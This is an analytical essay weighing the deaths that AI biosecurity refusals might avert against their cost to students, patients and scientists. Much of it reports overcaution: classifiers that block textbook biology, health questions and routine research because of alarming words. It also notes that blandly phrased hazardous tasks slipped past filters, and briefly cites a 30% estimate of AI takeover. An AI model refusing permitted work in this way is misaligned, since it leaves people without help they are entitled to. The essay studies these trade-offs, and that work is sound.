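A closed developer's lead over open-weight models gives its limits some value even if everyone can get the same help eventually. Suppose a new model can coach novices well enough to add 12,000 expected deaths a year, Righetti's central figure, and open-weight models match it four months later. The most that a limit can avert is:

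**Deaths averted = yearly harm × e × months of lead ÷ 12**

If the limit works perfectly, e is 1 and the answer is 12,000 × 4 ÷ 12, or about 4,000 deaths. With a six-month lead it would be 6,000, and with a ten-month lead it would be 10,000. These are upper bounds, because no safeguard is perfect and a rival closed model may offer the same help sooner.

The 4,000 is also a one-time total, because the limit averts almost nothing once people can download an open model with the same capability. It would recur every year only if a new capability of the same size arrived each year and open models always took four months to match it.

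Better defences make a delay more valuable only if the delay helps them arrive sooner. Supporters of delay usually add that defences improve in the meantime. According to the newsletter Import AI (2026), UK AISI made this point about cybersecurity, warning that defenders have a "short window to prepare" before open models catch up. Suppose better screening of DNA orders will halve the risk a year from now, with or without a delay. A four-month limit still averts 4,000 deaths, because it removes four months of risk at the full rate. If defenders use the warning to introduce the screening four months earlier, the limit averts a further 2,000.

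A developer that relies on this argument should therefore be able to say who is using the time and for what. Four months is long enough to patch a lot of software but short for passing a screening law or stockpiling a vaccine.

Open-weight models already have virtually all textbook virology. For any knowledge they have, the lead is zero months, so delaying access to it prevents almost no harm. The delay argument can justify restricting the newest research abilities of a model such as Fable 5, but not refusing to answer the student.

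### Greenblatt's estimate for open-weight models

The harm from open-weight models could be much larger than 12,000 deaths a year. In *When is it important that open-weight models aren't released?* (2025), Ryan Greenblatt, who works on AI safety, estimates that open-weight models able to significantly help amateurs make biological weapons would kill about 100,000 people a year in expectation. His baseline is a world where nobody releases such models openly and closed models have strong safeguards.

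Most of Greenblatt's estimate of 100,000 deaths a year comes from a small chance of a pandemic like COVID-19, which Greenblatt says killed around 30 million people. Greenblatt thought the models would raise the yearly chance of such a pandemic by "somewhat more than 0.1%". A rise of 0.1% gives 30,000 deaths a year, so the remaining 70,000 must come from a higher probability or from even worse pandemics. Righetti's AI scenario has a larger rise in probability, from 0.15% to 1.0%, but its 12,000 added deaths work out at about 1.4 million per additional epidemic. The two estimates therefore differ mainly in the assumed severity of the pandemic. Greenblatt's figure is within Righetti's 90% range, which has an upper limit of 305,000.

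In a comment on the post, Vasco Grilo asked whether any model supported the figure. Grilo estimated that epidemics and pandemics killed an average of 0.0287% of the world's population a year from 1900 to 2023, equivalent to 2.36 million deaths a year at the 2025 population. Greenblatt's figure would increase that by about 4%, and Grilo had little idea whether this was too high or too low. Greenblatt replied that more formal models based on expert surveys existed but were probably not yet public.

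Grilo's historical average is not enough to answer the question. If the 1918 influenza killed 50 million of the roughly 1.8 billion people then alive, it alone accounts for over three quarters of that average. The record of natural epidemics also provides no estimate of how many people would try to start one.

Weighed only against ordinary economic benefits, releasing these models looked harmful to Greenblatt, since the deaths would be equivalent to a loss of $100 billion to $1 trillion a year. But Greenblatt was more worried about people losing control of far more powerful AI systems, and put the chance of an AI takeover at roughly 30%. Open weights let outside researchers study and modify models, and they make the public more aware of what AI can do. Greenblatt thought these benefits probably outweighed even 100,000 deaths a year, and did not conclude that people should campaign against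 release.

Greenblatt would not advocate for release either, because the deaths were a large harm and the gain was uncertain. The balance would change once models could greatly speed up AI research or the development of new biological weapons. One commenter on Greenblatt's post doubted the main benefit, pointing out that safety researchers had barely used the weights of DeepSeek's largest models and mostly worked with small ones.

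The estimate of 100,000 deaths is for models that anyone can download, and a closed developer cannot prevent those deaths by refusing its own users. This limits what the estimate supports, even for someone who rejects the argument about AI takeover. If open-weight models have already passed Greenblatt's threshold, a high estimate makes the closed developer's limits on textbook knowledge look less useful, because the dangerous alternative is already available. They may have passed it, since Greenblatt gave o3 perhaps a 35% chance of exceeding the danger thresholds in companies' safety policies, and several open-weight models now score above 50% on the text-only part of the virology test.

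Greenblatt instead recommended measures that target the alternatives. Filtering virology out of open-weight models' training data might cut the risk by a factor of two or three, and much better screening of DNA orders could remove most of it.

### Norms and laws

One company's limit could also matter by persuading others to adopt it. Marshall and colleagues point out that when every leading model refuses a request, an attacker gains nothing by asking another one. Developers have shown some signs of agreement. In June 2026, the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, along with AI leaders from Microsoft and Meta, signed an open letter calling for more safeguards against AI-derived bioweapons, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026).

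None of those five people leads a Chinese developer, and Chinese open-weight models are among the most permissive. A shared rule about refusals would also have little effect on open-weight models, so it would have to cover what goes into training or which models developers release. Greenblatt was unpersuaded by the related argument for opposing fairly safe open releases now to set a precedent against dangerous ones later, because that opposition would require a large political fight for a doubtful gain.

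The chance of setting an industry norm is a reasonable argument for limiting hazardous detail, which several developers already try to do, but a weak one for withholding general biology. Nearly every other developer answers nearly every benign prompt, so others have not begun to follow a company that refuses textbook virology. Even if every developer refused, the same material would still be available in textbooks.

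### Controlling data at the source

Governments could also restrict the data that dangerous abilities depend on. In February 2026, more than 100 researchers endorsed a framework for treating a narrow band of biological data somewhat like sensitive health records, according to Axios' *AI's big biosecurity blind spot*. This would include data linking a virus's genes to traits such as how easily it spreads or evades immunity. Most biological data would stay open, legitimate researchers could still get the restricted data, and governments would regularly review the restrictions.

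Jassi Pannu of Johns Hopkins University, who co-wrote the framework, said the main concern is specialised models trained on genetic sequences, rather than ordinary chatbots. Some developers of these models already leave out viral data voluntarily, but that is not enough if the data remain on the web, because someone else can download the finished model and train it on what is missing. Controlling access to the data at the source prevents this for every model at once, which no single developer can do.

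The approach has a good chance of working where data are scarce. NTI's *AIxBio Horizon Scan Spring 2026* (2026), from a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological threats, calls data a "critical bottleneck" for AI in biology. The approach also addresses the most serious part of H, since the discovery of new viruses raised Righetti's estimate to about 50,000 deaths a year. Its main weakness is that nobody can withdraw data already online, so it is useful mostly for future datasets. It does not support withholding general knowledge, because nobody can control access to a fact printed in thousands of textbooks.

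### A value for u

A single developer's refusal to give textbook explanations stops almost no one except people who give up before trying another source. The friction estimate puts this group at about 0.6% if switching takes an hour and 5% if it takes a day. Some people may not know that other models would answer, or may not trust them, so a reasonable range for u is 0.01 to 0.1, with 0.02 as a working value.

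Multiplying the 600 deaths a year that textbook explanation might add by a u of 0.02 gives about 12 deaths a year. Using the low ends of the ranges for g and u gives about 2, and using the high ends gives about 360. These figures all use an H of 12,000 and assume the safeguard never fails.

The value of u is higher for advanced research help. When only one company offers an ability, u for that ability may be close to 1, and it falls as rivals catch up. If such abilities arrive about once a year and open-weight models match each one after four months, u averages at most about a third.

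## Counting the cost to students, clinicians and researchers

Under the working values so far, one developer's limit on textbook explanations prevents about 12 deaths a year. It also interrupts students, patients, doctors and scientists, and their combined loss is C. Estimating C requires knowing how many legitimate requests the safeguards block and how much the person asking loses each time. Several teams measured blocking in 2026, but there is far less evidence about the value of the blocked answers.

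### Health questions in Fable 5's first days

In *Safety-Filter Fallback on Consumer Health Questions During the Initial Claude Fable 5 Deployment*, Adiniaev, Omar and colleagues (2026) typed 500 questions from a public collection of health searches into Claude Fable 5 between 9 and 12 June, the four days before its suspension. The classifier sent 243 of them (48.6%) to Opus 4.8 before Fable began to answer. Fable started to answer the other 257, but the safeguards cut off 21 of those answers partway through, so only 236 questions (47.2%) got a complete answer from Fable.

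| Questions | Sent to the fallback model |
|---|---|
| **By subject** | |
| Oncology | 88.9% (32 of 36) |
| Reproduction and obstetrics | 79.3% (23 of 29) |
| Infectious disease | 68.0% (34 of 50) |
| Mental and behavioural health | 26.3% (5 of 19) |
| **By type** | |
| Prognosis or severity | 63.1% (101 of 160) |
| Definition | 49.6% (137 of 276) |
| Diagnosis or treatment | 1.8% (1 of 55) |

Several of these groups are small, so their exact ranking means little. But a classifier that tracked pandemic risk would be unlikely to stop more questions about cancer than about infections. Vocabulary is a more likely explanation. The classifier stopped 21 of the 22 questions containing "survive" and 47 of the 54 containing "cured", but almost none that began with "how do I know". It stopped a question about whether low blood pressure causes blue lips but allowed the same question about high blood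 pressure. Adiniaev and colleagues caution that wording and medical subject varied together in their sample, so they could not separate their effects.

These results are compatible with Anthropic's figure that fewer than 5% of all sessions fall back. If health questions made up 4% of sessions and half of those fell back, they would add only two percentage points to the overall rate.

The 48.6% is the rate of fallback to Opus 4.8, whose answers Adiniaev and colleagues did not record. Most of these people probably got a reasonable reply from a slightly weaker model. The 21 broken-off answers are more worrying, because a reader may see a frightening statement about an illness without the qualification that would have followed it.

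### Refusals of research tasks

Scientists increasingly use AI agents, which can open files, run software and work through a task in many steps. *BioSecBench-Refusal* (Wintermute, Bhasin and colleagues, 2026) tested how often agents refuse research tasks. Fourteen specialists wrote 61 routine tasks adapted from published studies, and 46 "red-team" tasks that look like ordinary research but conceal a hazard in an attached data file. The team ran every task three times on 16 configurations, each pairing a model with the software that operates it. The configurations refused between 7% and 74% of the routine tasks and between 1% and 62% of the red-team tasks, and nearly all of them refused routine tasks more often than red-team tasks.

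Across the 16 configurations, the two refusal rates were strongly correlated (0.91). Wintermute and colleagues take this as a sign that the surface wording of a request triggers both kinds of refusal. The routine tasks were full of terms like "pathogen" and "immune evasion". The red-team tasks avoided the most obvious terms but still used technical phrases, such as "protein expression", that a filter might recognise.

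The correlation between refusal rates on routine and red-team tasks does not establish that the filters failed to detect the hazards. Some developers set stricter filters than others, and a strict filter refuses more of everything, so the two rates could rise together even if every filter detected hazards well. Half of the configurations also used Anthropic models, so the 16 data points are less independent than they look. Two other results are better evidence of this failure. Filters that detected the hazards would refuse the red-team tasks more often than the routine ones, but nearly every configuration did the reverse. Most refusals also came from the provider's filter, before the model had reasoned about the files in which the hazards were hidden.

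So the filters blocked many scientists for using alarming words and missed many hazardous requests that were phrased blandly. They do better against people who ask openly, since the Claude models refused about 95% of BioTIER's hazardous prompts. A word-sensitive filter therefore has some value against careless attackers, but much of the burden falls on researchers whose subject has an alarming vocabulary.

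GPT-5.5's refusals affect some users much more than others. A student could use it for a whole course without noticing a limit that stops a virologist several times a day. It answered 98–100% of BioTIER's benign prompts, which are single questions. In one configuration tested by Wintermute and colleagues, however, about 44% of the routine research tasks were refused, 40% by OpenAI's filter and 4% by the model itself.

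### Why a raw refusal rate can mislead

A refusal rate alone does not show whether a model refuses the right requests. Weidener, Brkić and colleagues (2026), in *RefusalBench*, tested this with 47 sets of three protein-design requests. The requests in each set have the same form but different targets: a human protein, a protein from a serious pathogen, and one from a tightly regulated pathogen or a toxin. Refusal rates across the 19 models tested in May 2026 ranged from under 1% to about 95%.

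Neither end of that range indicates good judgement. Kimi K2.6, an open-weight Chinese model, was at the top, refusing 95% of requests. Since a third of the requests were benign, it must have refused more than four fifths of those. Mistral Large 3, at the bottom, seldom refused any request, including 15 extra ones that were openly harmful.

Weidener and colleagues prefer Youden's J, the refusal rate for the riskiest targets minus the refusal rate for the benign ones. A model that refuses everything or nothing scores 0, and one that refuses all of the riskiest targets and none of the benign ones scores 1. Grok 4.20 had the highest J (0.787), although six other models refused more requests overall. Claude Opus 4.7 had a J 65% lower than earlier versions and was no better at detecting risky requests, so its extra refusals fell mainly on harmless work.

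Even J depends on someone's decision about what a model should refuse. One of the riskiest requests in *RefusalBench* is to design a protein that binds to a bacterial toxin, and refusing it counts in the model's favour. Wintermute and colleagues include a very similar request among their routine tasks, where a refusal counts against the model. It asks for molecules that bind to a snake toxin, and they class it as routine because it resembles antivenom development. They also say that their routine tasks are legitimate but not perfectly safe, so an estimate of C that treats every refused task as an error will be too high. An estimate that excludes every task involving a toxin or pathogen will leave out much of medicine.

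### What the August changes overtook

The 48.6% rate was measured on a version of Fable 5 that no longer exists. If August's 85% cut in biology fallbacks applied evenly to the 500 health questions, the rate would now be about 7%. It could be lower for cancer and higher for infectious disease, which overlaps with virology. Adiniaev and colleagues suggest asking a later version the same questions, which would establish the current rate with little effort.

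The August update does not directly affect the two research benchmarks, because neither included Fable 5. Their results are becoming dated because developers have since replaced most of the models tested, but the problem persists. In September, Claude Opus 5.5 refused to explain how a standard laboratory method works, and in early November it still answered only 56.7% of BioTIER's benign prompts. C is therefore much lower now than in June for patients and students, but there is little sign of a similar improvement for people who work in biology.

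### Students, patients and clinicians

The alternatives that make a limit easy for attackers to get around also make it less harmful to everyone else. Anyone who sets u near zero because ChatGPT will answer what Claude refuses has to accept that a student can also get the explanation from ChatGPT, with a delay of only a minute or two. C can still be large, because students vastly outnumber attackers.

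In June, students faced the most indiscriminate blocking. *Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement*, a small test with no named author, tested Fable 5 on 120 multiple-choice questions from a standard academic benchmark. The classifier blocked 43 of them, including 11 of 15 in virology and all 15 in high-school biology. One of the blocked questions was about natural selection in giraffes. Opus 4.8 answered all 120 questions.

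The test ran through Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, where blocked prompts returned errors and no other model answered them. *Claude’s Benchmark Problems* reports that Claude Code normally passed flagged prompts to Opus 4.8, so the outcome apparently depended on the setup. A student asking about the giraffes would have lost almost nothing with that fallback, because Opus could answer the question, but would have had to look elsewhere without it. Since August, general coursework should mostly get through.

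Patients, too, have good alternatives to Fable for most questions. Adiniaev and colleagues put the same 500 questions to Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, which answered 218 of the 243 that Fable had declined. Gemini declined 95 of the 500, but only 25 of those were questions Fable had also declined. However, a worried person may not think to try another system, or may take the refusal as a sign of bad news.

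Questions about diagnosis or treatment, which matter most to clinicians at the bedside, were the least affected. Only one of the 55 fell back, even in June. Clinicians can also consult colleagues, guidelines and reference works, so they mainly lose speed on unusual cases, particularly infections, where virology and patient care overlap. Anthropic says that since August healthcare professionals can get more help from Fable 5 with clinical tasks, but it published no figures for this group.

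### Researchers

Researchers lose more because their requests are harder and a refusal can stop work already under way. In *Censoring policies for Biology in the name of the 'Trusted Access'*, a thread on OpenAI's user forum, one scientist describes leaving OpenAI's Codex agent running overnight before a deadline, but it halted with a notice about biological risk. A virologist in Taiwan asked whether the acidity of cells changes while a virus replicates in them, and blames the system's refusal on the words "virus" and "replication". An immunology doctoral student in the United States reports being unable to use the model for half of their work.

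Several people in the thread looked into OpenAI's verified access and found that it was closed to personal accounts. Many academics pay for AI themselves because their universities do not, so verified access is hardest to get for people in small or poorly funded laboratories. The scientist with the deadline adds that researchers in countries such as Brazil already have less computing, software and laboratory material than their competitors.

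When a model refuses, the usual substitute is another model, which can work well. *Asking open models about molecular biology* (2026) describes a test on a method that Opus 5.5 refused to discuss and that helps laboratories identify microbes in patients' samples from their DNA. Joshua Quick, a molecular biologist who knows the method well, wrote the question and graded the answers. The older Opus 5 scored 75%. Two open-weight models, Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, scored up to 85%, and DeepSeek's answer took three and a half minutes and cost five cents. One question graded by one person is not enough to rank the models, but it shows that a refusal by a leading model may delay an expert by only a few minutes.

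Switching models is harder in automated work. Weidener and colleagues point out that when a model directs a chain of specialised programs, a refusal at any step ends the run. If each step has a 4% chance of a mistaken refusal, a ten-step job has about a 34% chance of failing. They cite an earlier test of protein-design agents in which three of six leading models refused every task. A laboratory can rebuild its system around a different model, but that takes days, and a later change to the new model's filter could break it again. *Asking open models about molecular biology* describes Claude's filters as erratic, because they allowed free discussion of the genomes of dangerous viruses in the same week that they blocked a question about DNA structure.

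Fallback also protects researchers less than it protects students, because the fallback model has its own filters. Wintermute and colleagues found that Anthropic's Opus models, including Opus 4.8, were the strictest they tested. A virologist whom Fable 5 passes to an Opus model may therefore be refused a second time.

### Public-health staff in an outbreak

A pathogen's name is most likely to set off a filter just when health agencies need answers about it. In May 2026, a Hacker News user called pell reported in *Claude Flags Hantavirus Vaccine Questions as Security Risk* that Claude Opus 4.7 had paused a chat after being asked how one would develop a hantavirus vaccine. Questions about the virus itself had gone through. The app offered pell an older model, Sonnet 4, instead. A second user asked a different Claude model to forecast the spread of hantavirus in the United States and got the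 same pause notice.

Nobody in the thread claimed to work in public health, so the thread is evidence only that ordinary outbreak questions can set off the filters. Epidemiologists have their own forecasting software and can call on vaccine specialists, and a general account of vaccine development is easy to find. They would miss a capable model most for rapid work, such as adapting a forecasting program or summarising fifty new papers overnight. Switching to another model may also take them longer than it takes students, since an agency may allow its staff only one approved AI product. Delay matters during an outbreak because, if cases double every week, a response that starts one day later starts with about 10% more cases.

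### Silent losses and loud complaints

Most of these losses go unrecorded. People who lose a minute have no reason to report it, and those who give up on a question usually disappear from the record. Developers can count how often their classifiers trigger, but they can't see whether the user found an answer elsewhere or abandoned the project. Auditors mostly look for unsafe answers. Adiniaev and colleagues argue that nobody would notice if fallbacks on ordinary health questions doubled, while a similar rise in invented facts would cause alarm.

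Refusal counts also miss answers with unacknowledged gaps. In Weidener and colleagues' tests, nine of 18 leading models often helped with the riskiest requests but left out something substantial. A student probably won't notice such an omission, though a specialist may.

An attack aided by an AI model would have identifiable victims and a company to blame. If a classifier makes a drug arrive three months late, nobody can name the patients the drug would have saved in that time, and nobody will trace the delay to the classifier. A developer that responds to blame will therefore tend to give too much weight to the harm from attacks relative to the harm from delayed research.

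Complaints, by contrast, overstate the cost. The people who post on forums are the angriest users, and outsiders can't check what they asked. In LatchBio's *Benchmarking Refusals in Agentic Biology*, Patrick Boyle describes daily "frustration" with using frontier AI for bioengineering, but he helped create the benchmark that the article promotes. Complaints also tend to describe a fallback to another model as a total loss. pharmaphorum's *Anthropic puts life sciences at heart of new AI model* quotes a former Anthropic scientist, Behnam Neyshabur, parodying the new model: "Working on AI for cancer? Sorry, I can't help you." In most such cases an Opus model would have tried to help, so the user lost only the difference between two good models.

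*Anthropic, please don't ruin bio for everyone*, an essay by an anonymous biologist, objects that Fable 5's launch safeguards blocked coursework and questions about personal health, and warns that such limits could hold back treatments. But it also argues that medicine is slowed by experiments rather than by a shortage of reasoning. If that is right, blocking a reasoning tool delays medicine less than the essay's title suggests. Such complaints are most useful for identifying the kinds of work the filters interrupt, while measured blocking rates are a better basis for estimating the total harm to users.

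### Putting a price on lost answers

For everyday questions, the calculation is a simple product:

**C = users × affected questions per user × loss per question**

Suppose an AI model has a billion users, each of whom runs into the limit on two questions a year and loses 50 cents each time. C is then $1 billion a year. All three inputs are assumptions. Fifty cents is the value of about 90 seconds at $20 an hour, roughly the time it takes to notice a refusal, open another chatbot and paste the question in. Two questions a year would be the result if people asked 20 health or biology questions a year and a classifier stopped one in ten.

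The loss per question is the most important of the three because it differs so much between a refusal and a fallback. Suppose that after a refusal, four in five people switch to another source and lose 50 cents each, while the fifth gives up on an answer worth $3. The average loss is then $1. After a fallback, nobody has to switch. If one answer in a hundred is bad enough to waste ten minutes, the average loss is about 3 cents.

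| Assumed limit | Affected questions per user a year | Loss per question | Yearly cost for a billion users | Equivalent deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal, one user in five gives up | 2 | $1.00 | $2 billion | 229 |
| Refusal, everyone switches | 2 | $0.50 | $1 billion | 114 |
| Fallback at the June 2026 rate | 10 | $0.03 | $300 million | 34 |
| Fallback at a lower rate | 2 | $0.03 | $60 million | 7 |

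The last column divides the cost by $8.75 million, the US value of a statistical life that Righetti used. At $3 million per death, each figure in that column would be nearly three times as high. The third row assumes that 10 of the 20 questions fall back, the same proportion as in Adiniaev and colleagues' sample. Reducing those 10 by 85% would leave 1.5, close to the two in the other rows.

Perhaps no single developer has a billion users who ask about biology, but the number is consistent with the estimate of H, which assumes that every would-be attacker could use the unrestricted model. A developer with a tenth of the world's users would reach about a tenth of the attackers and impose about a tenth of the burden on users, so the comparison comes out the same.

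Averages also understate the losses of the people most affected. If 500,000 scientists work in the restricted fields and each wastes five hours a year on refusals, at $50 an hour, that adds $125 million, or about 14 equivalent deaths. This is twice the cost of the lower fallback rate for all one billion ordinary users. If the forum complaints are typical and each scientist loses closer to fifty hours, the added cost is $1.25 billion.

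### Slower drugs and vaccines

When a limit delays a medicine, most of the harm falls on future patients, so lost time is a poor measure of it. The size of the harm depends on how much a frontier model speeds up the work and how much of that speedup a researcher keeps after a fallback.

When Anthropic launched Fable 5, it said the underlying model had made some aspects of drug design about ten times faster, according to pharmaphorum. Anthropic's *How Claude is accelerating protein design and analytical chemistry* (2026) reports laboratory results for one of those aspects, the design of binders, which are small proteins that attach to a chosen target, as many medicines do. A specialist typically needs weeks or months for each target. Claude models designed binders in sessions of 24 or 48 hours, almost without human help, and two outside companies made and tested them. The binders succeeded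 against 14 of 15 targets.

The comparison between models is more relevant to C than the headline. In sessions of the same kind, 26.7% of Mythos Preview's designs worked, compared with 22.6% of Opus 4.8's and 10–15% in a typical project. To get 100 working binders, a team would need about 375 designs from the stronger model or 442 from the weaker one. The extra designs would be inconvenient but would not mean losing a drug, and only Opus succeeded on one important target, an inflammation signal called TNFα. However, the newest restricted models may have a larger lead over their fallbacks than Mythos Preview had over Opus 4.8.

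An ordinary laboratory may not get the benefit of Opus, however. Anthropic ran these sessions itself, with access to thousands of hours of computing on specialised chips. Opus's filters can block outsiders who request protein design. Weidener and colleagues tested such requests and found that the odds of a refusal were about 21 times as high with Anthropic's models as with others. Researchers who are refused can use another company's model, seek verified access, or run the specialised design programs that Claude operated in Anthropic's sessions.

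Some research help is unaffected. In the second half of Anthropic's report, Opus 5, a model open to everyone, identified a compound and determined its purity from raw instrument files in under 25 minutes, a task that usually takes a chemist half an hour to an hour.

Design is also a small part of making a drug. Anthropic acknowledges that a binder is only a first step, that laboratory testing still takes weeks, and that much of the remaining delay comes from policy and operations. Its anonymous critic says much the same about clinical trials. If a drug takes ten years to develop, including three months of design, making design ten times faster saves 2.7 months, or about 2% of the total.

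We can roughly estimate how many deaths such delays would cause. Suppose the new drugs that reach patients each year save 100,000 lives annually, and a limit delays 1% of those drugs by 2.7 months because researchers find no good substitute for the model. The delay would cause about 225 deaths, and the loss would recur with each year's new drugs. If researchers could use a slightly weaker model and lost only a week, it would cause about 19. The share of drugs affected is the weakest assumption, since no one has measured it.

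*When AI safety blocks vaccine research* (2026) describes a scientist working on Lassa fever who was delayed only as long as it took to try a third chatbot. But limits on whole subjects, such as toxicology, can do damage that is hard to foresee. Anthropic gives the example of captopril, a drug for high blood pressure that scientists developed by isolating toxic components of snake venom.

These deaths belong in C only when the limit covers research methods. A drug developer doesn't need a model to explain how viruses evade immunity, so a limit on textbook explanations alone delays almost no medicines. Its C is just the everyday cost, about $60 million a year with a working fallback or $1–2 billion without one. A limit like Fable 5's, which covers virology, toxicology and molecular design, adds the scientists' wasted hours and between a handful and a few hundred deaths from slower drugs. It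 also withholds help that is harder to find elsewhere, so any estimate that uses the higher C must also use a higher g and u.

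## Comparing harm with cost, and how far rare extremes decide the answer

If a model refuses textbook virology questions, its users lose about $1–2 billion a year. If a fallback model answers instead, they lose about $60 million. To judge whether either loss is justified, we have to assign a dollar value to the deaths that the limit prevents. The illustrative example below uses a value of u deliberately chosen to favour the limit.

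### A worked example

Suppose H is 12,000 deaths a year, g is 5%, u is 30% and e is 80%. Then:

**12,000 × 0.05 × 0.30 × 0.80 = 144 deaths averted a year**

At $8.75 million per death, the limit is worth about $1.3 billion a year. Spread over a billion users, that is about $1.30 each, so the limit does more good than harm if it costs the average user less than $1.30 a year. At $20 an hour, that is just under four minutes of a person's time.

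With these inputs, the costs and benefits of refusing are close. Refusing costs $1.00 per user a year if everyone switches to another source, slightly less than the benefit. If one person in five gives up instead, it costs $2.00, clearly more than the benefit.

The tie between harm and cost depends on u. For a single developer that refuses textbook explanations, a reasonable range was 0.01 to 0.1, with 0.02 as the working value. A u of 0.30 is more realistic for advanced research help that rivals take months to match. At 0.02, the limit averts about 10 deaths a year, and the break-even point drops to 8 cents, or 15 seconds of each user's time. Even the cheaper kind of refusal then costs 12 times what it saves.

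An e of 80% may also be too high, because the agents that Wintermute and colleagues tested often failed to refuse tasks with a concealed hazard.

Fallback costs only 6 cents per user and seems to pass easily, but the estimate of 144 deaths averted assumes that the safeguard stops 80% of the misuse (e), and a fallback model that explains virology nearly as well stops very little. To justify its $60 million cost, the safeguard has to avert about seven deaths a year. In the example, it could avert at most 180, so an e of 4% would be enough. With u at 0.02, it could avert at most 12, and e would have to be nearly 60%, which is implausible when the second model answers the same question.

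### Changing one input at a time

Each row of this table changes only one input from the original example. The last column shows the most the limit could cost the average user before it did more harm than good.

| Change to the example | Deaths averted a year | Break-even cost per user |
|---|---|---|
| None | 144 | $1.26 |
| H = 650 (few people would try) | 8 | $0.07 |
| H = 2,000 (the six experts) | 24 | $0.21 |
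| H = 6,000 (all eleven reviewers) | 72 | $0.63 |
| H = 50,000 (AI also helps discover viruses) | 600 | $5.25 |
| Average severity of an epidemic cut fourfold | 36 | $0.32 |
| Mean of the simulations instead of the median | About 600 | About $5.20 |
| g = 0.02 | 58 | $0.50 |
| g = 0.30 | 864 | $7.56 |
| u = 0.01 | 5 | $0.04 |
| u = 0.10 | 48 | $0.42 |
| e = 50% | 90 | $0.79 |
| Value of a life = $3 million | 144 | $0.43 |
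| Value of a life = $1.3 million | 144 | $0.19 |

The last two rows overstate how much the value of a life matters. *Calculating the Costs and Benefits of Advance Preparations for Future Pandemics* (Glennerster, Snyder and Tan, 2023) takes its global estimate of $1.3 million per life from an economist whose method gives $7.2 million for the United States. But $20 an hour is a rich-country value of time. If we scale it down in the same proportion, an hour is worth about $3.60, and the break-even point is still about three minutes per user.

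The table counts only deaths. Adding Righetti's estimate of economic damage would raise the benefit by about 7% at the US value of a life. Leaving out economic damage matters more at the lower value, because Glennerster and colleagues attribute 27% of expected pandemic losses to lost output and schooling.

### Mean against median

Expected harm is an average, but the 12,000 is the difference between two medians. A median is the same whether the worst simulated epidemic kills ten million people or a billion. Righetti's published ranges allow a rough estimate of the averages. The estimate assumes that the simulated deaths follow a lognormal curve, meaning that their logarithms follow a bell curve.

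1. On a bell curve, the 5th and 95th percentiles are 3.29 standard deviations apart.
2. With AI coaching, those percentiles are 1,200 and 305,000 deaths a year. The natural logarithm of their ratio is 5.54, so the standard deviation, σ, is 5.54 ÷ 3.29 = 1.68.
3. The mean of a lognormal curve is its median times exp(σ²/2), which here is 4.1. The median of 14,000 therefore becomes a mean of about 58,000.
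4. Without AI, the percentiles are 146 and 35,000, which makes the multiplier 4.0. The median of 2,000 becomes a mean of about 8,000.
5. The difference between the means is about 50,000 deaths a year, roughly four times the 12,000.

The lognormal curve is an imperfect fit, since one with the same percentiles as the AI scenario would have a median of about 19,000, not 14,000. Its upper tail also has no end, a problem Righetti warned the reviewers about. In their instructions, an example lognormal curve from 100,000 to 10 million deaths has an average of 2.7 million, which falls to 1.7 million once the forecaster rules out anything above 10 million. If cutting off the tail had a similar effect here, H would be about 31,000.

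A simpler calculation also gives a value above 12,000. AI coaching raises the yearly chance of an epidemic by 0.9 percentage points, and the average epidemic in the model kills 2.5 million people, so multiplying the two gives 22,500 deaths. For a true expected value, H should therefore be 20,000 to 50,000 in this scenario.

### Leaving out the largest epidemics

Sceptics may prefer to ignore epidemics larger than any on record. Righetti found that most sources on severity imply an average of 1–4.5 million deaths per epidemic, much of which comes from a small chance of an epidemic that kills more than 100 million. Excluding epidemics that large lowers the averages to 0.4–1.1 million, a roughly fourfold cut at the upper end. In the example, a fourfold cut lowers the deaths averted from 144 to 36.

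But applying that cut to the median of 12,000 removes the extremes twice, since a median already gives them almost no weight. It makes more sense to apply the cut to the mean, which lowers it from 50,000 to about 12,000. Even that is a severe cut, because the severity curve in Righetti's main scenario already produces very few epidemics above 100 million deaths.

The cut-off matters because of how the intensity of past epidemics is distributed. *Intensity and frequency of extreme novel epidemics* (Marani, Katul and colleagues, 2021) covers 395 epidemics from 1600 to 1945, before modern vaccines and drugs could end them, and measures each by its intensity, the share of the world's population it killed per year. The larger epidemics follow a power law, in which the chance of exceeding a given intensity is proportional to that intensity raised to the power of −0.71. An epidemic ten times as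 intense is therefore only about five times as rare. Each tenfold step up the scale adds roughly twice as many expected deaths as the step before, so the average has no finite value without a cut-off.

In practice the cut-off is the size of the human population, but Glennerster and colleagues used the same power law and excluded anything worse than the highest estimate for the 1918 influenza, which would mean about 140 million deaths a year today. With that cut-off, expected losses from deaths are $519 billion a year. Halving the cut-off lowers them to $339 billion, and doubling it raises them to $640 billion. Removing it, so that the only limit is human extinction, raises them to $1,283 billion, about two and a half times the original figure. These figures count only people alive at the time, and counting future generations too would give extinction far more weight.

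Ordinary pandemics still make up most of the tail. According to *Can a pandemic cause human extinction?*, 94% of expected epidemic deaths come from events that kill at least 0.1% of humanity in a year, or about eight million people today. COVID-19 came close to that rate, so it would be unreasonable to leave such events out. The dispute is about events ten or a hundred times larger, for which the record of natural epidemics may be a poor guide to deliberate attacks. The forecasters Righetti consulted, especially the subject experts, thought a human-caused epidemic with more than 100 million deaths was much less likely than the historical pattern implies. One possible reason is that such a virus is very hard to design.

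### Varying g and u together

With H at 12,000 and e at 80%, the break-even cost per user is $84 × g × u.

| | g = 0.02 | g = 0.05 | g = 0.30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| u = 0.01 | $0.02 | $0.04 | $0.25 |
| u = 0.02 | $0.03 | $0.08 | $0.50 |
| u = 0.10 | $0.17 | $0.42 | $2.52 |
| u = 0.30 | $0.50 | $1.26 | $7.56 |

A refusal costs at least $1.00 per user. When a single developer limits textbook explanations, u is at most 0.1, and that cost is justified only if g and u both take their highest values.

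Of these two inputs, u affects the result more. Varying u from 0.01 to 0.30 changes the result thirtyfold, while varying g across its range changes it fifteenfold and the treatment of rare extremes changes it about fourfold. Starting from the working values, raising u alone to 0.30 brings a refusal close to break-even, but raising g alone to the top of its range does not. H has an even wider range, from 650 to 50,000.

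A calculation that uses the mean for H should also use the means for g and u, because high values of an uncertain factor raise an average more than low values reduce it. If we treat the ranges for g and u as lognormal distributions centred on the working values, their means are about 0.07 and 0.026. With an H of 50,000, the limit then prevents about 71 deaths a year and breaks even at 62 cents per user.

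This is the best case for textbook refusals that doesn't depend on a special value for any input. It gives a much higher figure than the 8 cents from the working values, but still less than the $1.00–2.00 that a refusal costs. Rare extremes therefore bring a broad limit close to break-even, but not all the way. The result would reverse if the estimate of C were two or three times too high.

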